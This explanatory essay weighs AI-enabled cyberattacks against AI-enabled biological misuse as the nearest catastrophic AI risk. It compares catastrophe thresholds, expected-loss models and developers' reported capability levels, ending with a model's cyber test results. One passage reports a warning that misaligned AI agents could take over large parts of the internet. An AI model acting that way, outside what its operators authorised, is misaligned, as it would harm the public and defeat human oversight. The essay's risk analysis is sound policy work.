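# Whether AI-enabled cyber offense displaced biological misuse as the nearest-term catastrophic AI risk

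## The claim and the terms it uses

Since about 2023, developers, governments and researchers have tried to work out which deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe first. They have focused mainly on two possibilities. The first is biological misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen. The second is a cyberattack, in which attackers use a model to find flaws in software and break into the computers that run banks, hospitals, power grids or water systems. Until early 2025, most of the concern was about biological misuse. During 2026, after models became able to find and exploit software flaws at scale, many officials, company heads and analysts began to treat cyberattacks as the nearer danger.

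The strongest form of the claim is that a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack is now more likely to come first than a catastrophic AI-enabled biological attack. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, came close to this claim in June 2026. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had brought to light "very real risks to cybersecurity", and that biological risks "may soon follow". That autumn, Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* was blunter, calling cybersecurity "by far the most concerning area". It argues that hackers already have the tools, while a bioweapon still takes a laboratory and some expertise. Its example is a 26-year-old who allegedly broke into several South Korean banks with the help of AI coding software. It also concedes that no AI-aided hack has yet brought down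 a major institution.

Neither text gives a probability or a minimum size for the attack, and the claim can't be tested without a size. It doesn't need a date, because a cyberattack could be more likely than biological misuse to come first even if both were decades away.

Cyberattack can be the more imminent danger and biological misuse the more severe one. Imminence is how soon forecasters expect the first event above a stated size, and severity is how much harm the event does. Amodei, for example, writes in a footnote to his essay that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe may be much greater.

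How much attention governments give each danger is a separate question. It depends on recent news, budgets and what officials think they can regulate, so it can run ahead of the evidence or lag behind it. Under the law that Amodei proposes, outside testers would check large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Someone who expects a catastrophic cyberattack before a biological one can still support testing for both.

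Cyber risk can "displace" biological risk while both are rising, and evidence from 2025 suggests that biological risk has risen. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and generalist forecasters how the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would change as models improved. The specialists' median estimate rose sharply if a model could match top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, although most participants had not expected that until after 2030.

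### Four terms

A misuse channel is a route by which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as cyberattack or biological attack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also separates deliberate misuse from other harm. It puts harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon in one category, and harm that could equally come from an accident or from a system pursuing its own goals in another. It acknowledges that the two overlap in practice, and a model that helps someone synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

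Misuse and loss of control are easy to confuse in cyberattacks, because an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) can also break into systems that nobody told it to attack. That is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorized, in a way they cannot readily stop. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, the warning concerned misaligned agents, whose aims differ from those of their operators. The warning is therefore about a cyber catastrophe, but it is not evidence that human attackers are close to causing one.

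Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers can express it in percentage points. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* works through a case in which the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 points with AI. If 2 in 100 such graduates could do it unaided, 12 in 100 could do it with AI. The figure depends heavily on who the people are. A practising virologist gains little from instructions she already knows, and a person with no laboratory may gain nothing useful from even very good instructions. Uplift also covers only one of the many tasks in an attack.

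An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can filter requests, monitor users and cut them off. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a paper on AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers who use all these safeguards can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though never perfectly so. Open-weight models, he said, are "just hard to safeguard in the first place". He expects a very large AI-enabled attack to come from an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This applies to both cyber and biological misuse,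 which is why the release of weights comes up in arguments about each.

A capability level is a degree of dangerous ability in a model that triggers safeguards. OpenAI has levels named High and Critical; Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. A company tests a new model, decides whether it has reached a level, and if so adds protections or restricts access. Each company writes its own definitions, so OpenAI's Critical level for cyber and Anthropic's CB-2 are not measured on a common scale. A level describes what a model can do, not whether anyone with access to it wants to do harm.

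### Where each source draws the line at catastrophe

The catastrophe threshold is the number of deaths or the monetary loss above which a source calls an event catastrophic. The four sources that matter most for the comparison each use a different threshold.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, their 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The top level of the severity scale required, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, also lists infrastructure collapse across a continent and a total surveillance state at that level. The experts had to rate each risk at the highest level that any one kind of harm reached.

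The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its survey of May and June 2026, published as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used two thresholds. The lower is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The upper is a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Williams and colleagues counted only deaths in the biological study, which the same institute ran.

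The fourth source is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation, has the full text, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same figures.

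| Source | People | Money | Events that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Harm from any of 24 AI risks, late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP panel, lower line | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | Any AI-driven event, accidents included |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP panel, upper line | More than 10% of people alive, within five years | No money line | A global AI-related catastrophe |
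| Williams and colleagues, biological study | More than 100,000 deaths | No money line | A human-caused epidemic |
| SB 53, in AGORA's copy | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | One incident; a cyberattack only without meaningful human oversight |

The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the LEAP panel's lower one, although the two use the same financial threshold, which is 100 times the one in SB 53. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 and for Williams and colleagues, but in the Delphi study its death toll alone would make it only "severe", the second-highest level. Where a definition can be met by either deaths or financial losses, a cyberattack can qualify without killing anyone.

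The Delphi scale also has a gap between its "severe" level for financial loss, which ends at 10 billion dollars, and its "catastrophic" level, which begins at 100 billion. A cyberattack costing 40 billion fits neither level, and the published scale has no rule for which one an expert should have chosen.

SB 53's definition covers a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, a criminal who has a model write the attack code and then directs the break-in himself falls outside this part of the definition, however much damage he does. A ranking that used the act's definition unchanged would therefore leave out much of what people mean by AI-enabled hacking. Casper's group at the Belfer Center applied the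 act's thresholds (50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars) to terrorism incidents, which comes closer to the claim at issue.

### Why biology came first until 2025

The early public warnings were about pandemics. In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to get information relevant to causing new pandemics. The chatbots' safety training, which used human ratings to steer them away from harmful answers, had not prevented this. The researchers wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before public release, and developers to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data so that models could not disclose it. The same year, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a sealed container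 into the office building beside the West Wing of the White House. According to a RAND commentary, it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, along with ideas about weather and targets.

Developers shared the worry. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, but much less clear what form the risk would take or how to test for it. Governments began testing around then. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute's early evaluations covered chemistry, biology and hacking.

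Biological misuse was ranked first because its harm can keep growing after the attack. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Sarin harms only those it reaches, but a pathogen makes copies of itself, so a small initial release can "spiral into a worldwide calamity" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). The size of the disaster then depends little on the size of the group behind it. The infection also spreads while defenders develop a vaccine or a drug. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) calls biotechnology "offense-dominant" because misuse can do catastrophic harm that lagging defensive measures struggle to counteract.

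AI seemed to increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. The same paper cites an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus by established methods. If a chatbot could tutor others to that level, or show them a different way to get infectious samples, it would be more likely that someone able to attack also wanted to. This was the weakest step in the argument, because it assumed that lack of knowledge was what held people back. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) objected that biorisk was drawing significant focus and resources, and had entered emerging legislation, while the theory of how AI adds to it and the experiments meant to measure it both remained uncertain. The paper called for studies with proper control groups and realistic conditions, and for more attention to models built specifically for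 biology.

These discussions always included hacking. By March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues were treating attacks on power grids and water systems as a second route for terrorists. They judged that attackers had the advantage there too, because operators often leave the software in these systems without security updates for years. But the worldwide catastrophe in their account of terrorism is biological.

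### The shift in dates

- June 2023: Researchers report that students without scientific training got pandemic-related knowledge from chatbots.
- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues set bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure side by side as terrorist uses of AI.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, whose findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.
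- June 2026: Amodei writes that AI models now pose real cyber risks and that biological risks may soon follow.
- August 2026: More than 100 signatories warn in an open letter that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled cyberattacks, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: Panelists at a Washington event on AI and catastrophic risk warn of faster attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*.

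## How imminence and severity give different rankings

### Rate, waiting time and expected loss

For a harm threshold x, in deaths or dollars, r(x) is the average number of events per year that do at least that much harm. The average wait for the first such event measures imminence. If the rate holds steady, that wait is 1/r(x) years, so a rate of 0.05 a year means a wait of 20 years. Severity is the average harm of the events that pass x. It can be far larger than x, since an epidemic that passes a threshold of 100,000 deaths may go on to kill ten million people. The expected loss per year from these events is r(x) multiplied by their average harm. If one misuse channel produces events ten times as often as another but each does a hundredth of the harm, it ranks first on imminence but has only a tenth of the expected loss.

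An event with an average wait of 20 years can happen in any year. If its yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used this formula to turn a rate of 4 pandemics per 100 years into a 33.5% chance over a decade. The group counted four pandemics because the yearly death toll rose past about 0.012% of the world's population four times in the past century. The toll was above that level in 12 years, so counting each of those years as a separate event would have tripled the rate.

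Whether a cyber catastrophe is likely to come before a biological one depends on the rates of both. If the two kinds of catastrophe occur independently and at steady rates, the chance that the cyber one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, regardless of how severe either would be.

AI can change the rate and the harm separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks a cyber risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and the harm if it does. The first three factors determine the rate. A model that lets ten times as many people attempt the same attack shortens the wait for a successful one but doesn't change its severity. Assuming steady rates is also a simplification, because each new model may raise them. A channel with a lower rate today can become the more imminent one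 if its rate rises faster.

### A worked example

The cyber figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and kills 100 people, and a 1.5% chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The 1.5% is the median specialist's estimate, given to Williams and colleagues, for a world in which AI has reached certain biological capabilities. Adding deaths to dollars requires a dollar value for each death. The summary of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 10,000 expected deaths with $120 billion, which works out to $12 million per death.

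| Measure | Cyberattack at 5% a year (invented) | Epidemic at 1.5% a year | Epidemic at 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 20 years | 67 years | 333 years |
| Chance within three years | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 5 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Expected loss per year | $5.1 billion | $18 billion | $3.6 billion |

The cyberattack is clearly more imminent. Its probability is 5%, against 1.5% for the epidemic, so the chance that it comes first is 5 divided by 6.5, or about 77%. But the epidemic has 300 times as many expected deaths and more than three times the expected loss.

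The last column uses the specialists' baseline of 0.3% a year. The epidemic's expected loss drops to $3.6 billion and the cyberattack moves ahead in dollars as well, though the epidemic still accounts for sixty times as many deaths. The two losses are equal when the epidemic's rate is about 0.42% a year, so a small change in a rate that nobody has observed can reverse the order in dollars.

History can't settle that. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If fifty years passed without an attack, a true rate as high as 6% a year would still be consistent with the record at the 95% confidence level, and rates of 0.3% and 1.5% would both fit comfortably. Models of the attack don't narrow the estimate much either. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*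 multiplies six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths if an outbreak takes hold. It estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers once AI gives strong help with laboratory work and planning, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000.

The ranking is not very sensitive to the price put on a life. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) implies a price of about $8 million and reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses about $9 million. If the epidemic has a 1.5% chance of occurring each year, its expected loss exceeds the cyberattack's at any price above about $3.3 million. If the chance is 0.3%, the cyberattack's expected loss is larger at any price below about $17 million.

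A harder problem is that economists derive these prices from small risks, such as the extra pay people want for a more dangerous job. Pindyck and Martin expect that people would pay much more to avoid a substantial chance of death. They also note that the standard price, multiplied by a country's population, can exceed 40 years of the country's economic output. In their model, an event that kills 10% of the population reduces welfare by more than six times as much as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 10%. The conversion into dollars therefore probably understates the loss from an epidemic that killed a large share of the population.

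The example also understates the epidemic by leaving out its economic damage and treating the threshold of 100,000 deaths as the average. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a lone attacker's epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At the low rate of 0.3%, 2.5 million deaths means 7,500 expected deaths a year and an expected loss of $90 billion, nearly eighteen times the cyber figure. This calculation is rough because the two sources define the epidemic differently, but the cyberattack's lead in the last column clearly depends on the epidemic's death toll staying near the threshold.

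The invented 5% may also be too high. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimates from insurance claims that a cyber loss of $200 billion should occur about once in 206 years. On the same curve, the chance of a $100 billion loss is a bit under 1% a year. At that rate, the cyberattack would rank below the 1.5% epidemic even on imminence. But the claims date from 2020 to 2024, before models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. The estimate is also very unstable. When the researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, the 206-year figure had a standard deviation of 621 years. The true rate could therefore be 5%, but the estimate provides no particular reason to think so.

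### What the threshold does

Some definitions of catastrophe count either deaths or financial losses, while others count only deaths, so which of the two example events qualifies depends on the definition. In this example, the cyberattack costs slightly more than $100 billion and the epidemic kills slightly more than 100,000 people, so that neither falls exactly on a threshold. The table applies four thresholds described earlier: SB 53's (ignoring its clause on human oversight), the Delphi study's, the biological forecast's, and the LEAP panel's upper threshold.

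| Threshold | Cyberattack, 5% a year | Epidemic, 1.5% a year | More imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion | Counts | Counts | Cyberattack |
| More than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion | Counts, on money alone | Too few deaths | Cyberattack |
| More than 100,000 deaths | Too few deaths | Counts | Epidemic |
| More than 10% of the people alive | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Neither |

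Under the Delphi definition, the epidemic would still count if its economic cost passed $100 billion. At $12 million per life, that is equivalent to about 8,300 deaths, so the study's death threshold is 120 times as high as its cost threshold. The LEAP panel's lower threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion. Fifty deaths are equivalent to $0.6 billion at the same value per life, so an event can qualify far more easily through deaths than through economic cost. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion are close to equivalent.

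Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They add that experts may have focused on one kind and given less attention to others, for instance if financial harm was easy to quantify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic harm more loosely. Its examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and it gives no number for the disruption.

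In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about biological weapons, cited the Delphi study's 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030. Axios included the study's definition of a catastrophe, but readers can easily overlook that dollar losses can qualify instead of deaths. The category also covers cyberattacks, so the 12% isn't the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people, and readers can't work out from it how much of the risk is biological.

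Raising the severity threshold changes both the probability and the likely causes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would pass the panel's lower threshold by 2050. The median chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by the same year was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Panelists most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and they placed deliberate human weaponization of AI in a lower tier. Because they ranked these causes for the lower threshold, their ranking is weak evidence about what could kill hundreds of millions.

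### Rare events and heavy tails

How quickly events become rarer as their size increases determines how much of the expected loss comes from rare, very large events. Henderson and colleagues searched cyber insurance claims for events that hit more than one organization and found over 150. They measured size by the number of victims, because insured losses leave out whatever falls below the deductible or above the policy limit. The sizes were consistent with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same number, about 5.5 in their data.

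An event ten times as large is therefore only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds nearly twice as much expected loss as the step below it. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this, most of the total expected loss can come from events so rare that none are on record. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a similar slope in losses of personal identity data with more than 70,000 victims, where a loss ten times as large was about five times rarer.

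The probability of an epidemic appears to fall even more slowly as its death toll rises. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few enormous epidemics raised the average to 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate implies that, among the deadliest epidemics, one ten times as deadly is only about four times rarer. They also calculated that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths should kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record, because a limited record tends to miss the worst cases.

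These fits are less certain than they appear. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the epidemic data and found that a power law was possible, but that distributions with thinner tails could explain the data equally well. Two alternative distributions fitted the cyber data slightly better than the power law, though the difference was not statistically significant. Almost all the historical epidemics were natural, so they can help estimate how large an outbreak might grow but not how often someone will start one.

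Heavy tails aren't unique to biology, and the slopes of the two tails are too similar to explain why biology would overtake cyber at high thresholds. The slopes also measure different things, since one is based on organizations and the other on deaths. A ceiling on how many people a cyberattack can kill would put biology first. If hardly any cyberattack could kill more than a few hundred people, the rate of cyber events above 1,000 deaths would be close to zero, whereas an epidemic that has killed 1,000 people may be only beginning. The ceiling may be much higher when harm is measured in dollars, so cyber could keep its lead for longer as the threshold x rises.

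People's reactions limit the spread of both malware and disease. Henderson and colleagues note that during the 2017 NotPetya malware outbreak, unaffected companies began switching off their computers as they heard the news. Fear of infection slowed Covid-19 in a similar way. A power law fitted to smaller events may therefore overstate the largest ones.

Cirillo and Taleb argue that planners should look at the extremes for losses of this kind because averages are a poor guide. Their example is the Netherlands, where engineers designed dykes for the highest sea levels, not the average. That is a good reason to state tail risk alongside expected loss. An expected loss of $18 billion a year could mean losing $18 billion every year, or losing nothing for decades and then more than a trillion dollars at once.

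### Which danger to act on first

The risk more likely to come first can also be the less severe one. In the worked example, the cyberattack has a 77% chance of coming first, but it accounts for 5 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,500 for the epidemic. A government that moved its pandemic budget into network security because of the 77% figure would give up protection against the risk with 300 times the expected deaths.

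The opposite mistake is to infer urgency from severity. *safeguarding against global catastrophe*, by the security nonprofit NTI, describes a February 2025 exercise held with the Munich Security Conference, in which fictional extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. NTI concluded that such misuse is a plausible near-term risk and that the time to act is now. That may be right, but the fictional death toll isn't evidence for it, because a scenario shows how bad an event could be without showing how likely it is to happen soon.

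The urgency of a defense depends on how much expected loss it would prevent in the time it is delayed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median specialist put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. With the same AI capability, the figure fell to 0.4% if developers secured their models against misuse and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. At the prices in the worked example, delaying those measures by a year would result in 850 more expected deaths, or a loss of about $10 billion, which is twice the total expected loss from the invented cyberattack. If AI gave non-experts no such help, the expected loss from the delay would be far smaller.

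Dealing with the gravest danger first and then deciding what to do about the others is not a sound rule either. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, call that approach "intuitive and plausible—and wrong". One of their examples has two catastrophes, each of which would halve future consumption. Society would sacrifice up to 40% of its consumption to avert either one alone, and averting either costs 35%, so both look worth averting. But society would sacrifice only 60% to avert both. Once it has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth 33% of the remaining consumption but costs 35% of it, so the best choice is to avert only one. In another example, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert two of them but not the one that would be most beneficial to avert.

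Those results depend on costs that are large relative to the whole economy. Martin and Pindyck accept that a few small projects can be judged by the ordinary rule of carrying out each one whose benefit exceeds its cost. Repairing software and screening DNA orders would cost far less than a third of consumption, so governments can afford both. The ranking then matters mainly for allocating what is scarce in the short run, such as specialists and officials' time.

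There is a reasonable case for spending those scarce resources on the nearer danger first. It has a 14% chance of occurring within three years, which leaves little time to prepare. Many fixes for known software flaws are cheap, and they also help against attackers who don't use AI. Defenders and legislators can also learn from a first event what to change. Some LEAP panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

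Low cost, though, is an equally good reason to adopt a cheap biological measure. Relying on the first event for lessons is risky when losses are heavy-tailed. On the slopes above, roughly one in five or six cyber events that pass a threshold will also pass ten times that threshold, and for very large epidemics the share is about one in four. The risk is lower in cyber, where defenders see many small attacks before a large one. But they would learn little from a cyberattack about stopping an outbreak.

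The case for an early start on biology rests on how long its defenses take to build. Suppose, for illustration, that the cyber defense takes one year to build and the biological one ten, and that each works completely once it is ready. Starting the biological defense a year late leaves the eleventh year unprotected. If the epidemic's rate is still 0.3% by then, the delay costs $3.6 billion, less than the $5.1 billion for a year's delay on the cyber side, so the long building time does not strengthen the case for starting early. If AI has pushed the rate up to 1.5%, the delay costs $18 billion. Officials who wait for that rise before starting would face ten years at the higher rate, with a 14% chance of the epidemic before the defense is ready.

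## Biological and cyber capability levels that developers reported from 2025

Developers publish judgments about whether their models could give an attacker serious help. This is a narrower question than whether AI has raised the yearly rate of biological or cyber attacks, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic and OpenAI tie safeguards to these judgments, so there is a dated record of their decisions.

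Under the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The levels are meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far lower for deaths than the Delphi study's one million, but higher for financial damage.

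Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. By 2026 the company was using CB-1 and CB-2.

| Level | What a model must be able to do | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Applied since July 2025, as a precaution |
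| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | Not reached |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Applied since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Build working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |
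| Anthropic, CBRN threshold of 2024 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to create or deploy such weapons | Safeguards applied in May 2025 without a finding that a model had reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Reached by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help to produce novel chemical or biological weapons | Not reached by Claude Opus 5.5 |

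OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the High level in biology doesn't concern complete beginners. A hardened target is a system whose owners or makers have added extra defenses.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its earlier models had all run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, and protecting its weights from opportunistic theft. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

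The company had not found that Opus 4 needed this. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3, and it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that they did not. For the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had been able to conclude that ASL-3 was unnecessary. It released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, as Anthropic recorded in the system card for the two models. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.)

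The new protections used separate classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful material, to check users' messages and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow class of CBRN content. Anthropic aimed to stop extended help that would let a person do more than they could without a language model. It did not try to withhold single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The measures also did not cover misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, including hacking. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the machines where the weights were stored.

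On 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming" models to reach High in biology, and that it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that an OpenAI executive said the safeguards would need "near perfection".

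OpenAI's June post rated o3 below High, even though o3 had already matched top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. The rating and the result are compatible, because a good score on written laboratory problems doesn't establish that a novice could use the answers. But the level a developer reports depends heavily on where it sets the threshold. OpenAI's levels showed no change in April 2025, when the forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected implied a large one.

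OpenAI applied the High level a month later, on 17 July, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code by itself. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the decision precautionary because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had such evidence.

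Both companies therefore activated safeguards for biology first. They acted on uncertainty, since neither had shown that its model gave a novice enough help to make a weapon.

### The cyber levels, from High to Critical

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. As evidence, it cited capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

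The December post also described the High level differently. In April, a model had to automate operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. In December, it was enough to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems, or to develop working remote zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed) against well-defended systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April framework, had called the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated anything. The December wording covers that case, but its mention of zero-days in well-defended systems also moves High closer to Critical.

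In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber, again as a precaution. In August, the company treated the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna models it was releasing in ChatGPT as High in both cyber and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after results came in over a few days. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compared the moment to June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in biology. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

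OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold and is the first model the company has placed at that level. The 2025 framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient, and began the release on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

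The reported cyber capability level rose from High to Critical in about seven months. By then, the biological level had stayed at High for almost fourteen months.

### Astra's results in the two fields

Astra is the most useful case for comparing biological and cyber capabilities, because OpenAI tested the same model in both and published the results together, although the type of evidence differs between the two.

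OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cyber tests in which the company's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw and use it to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

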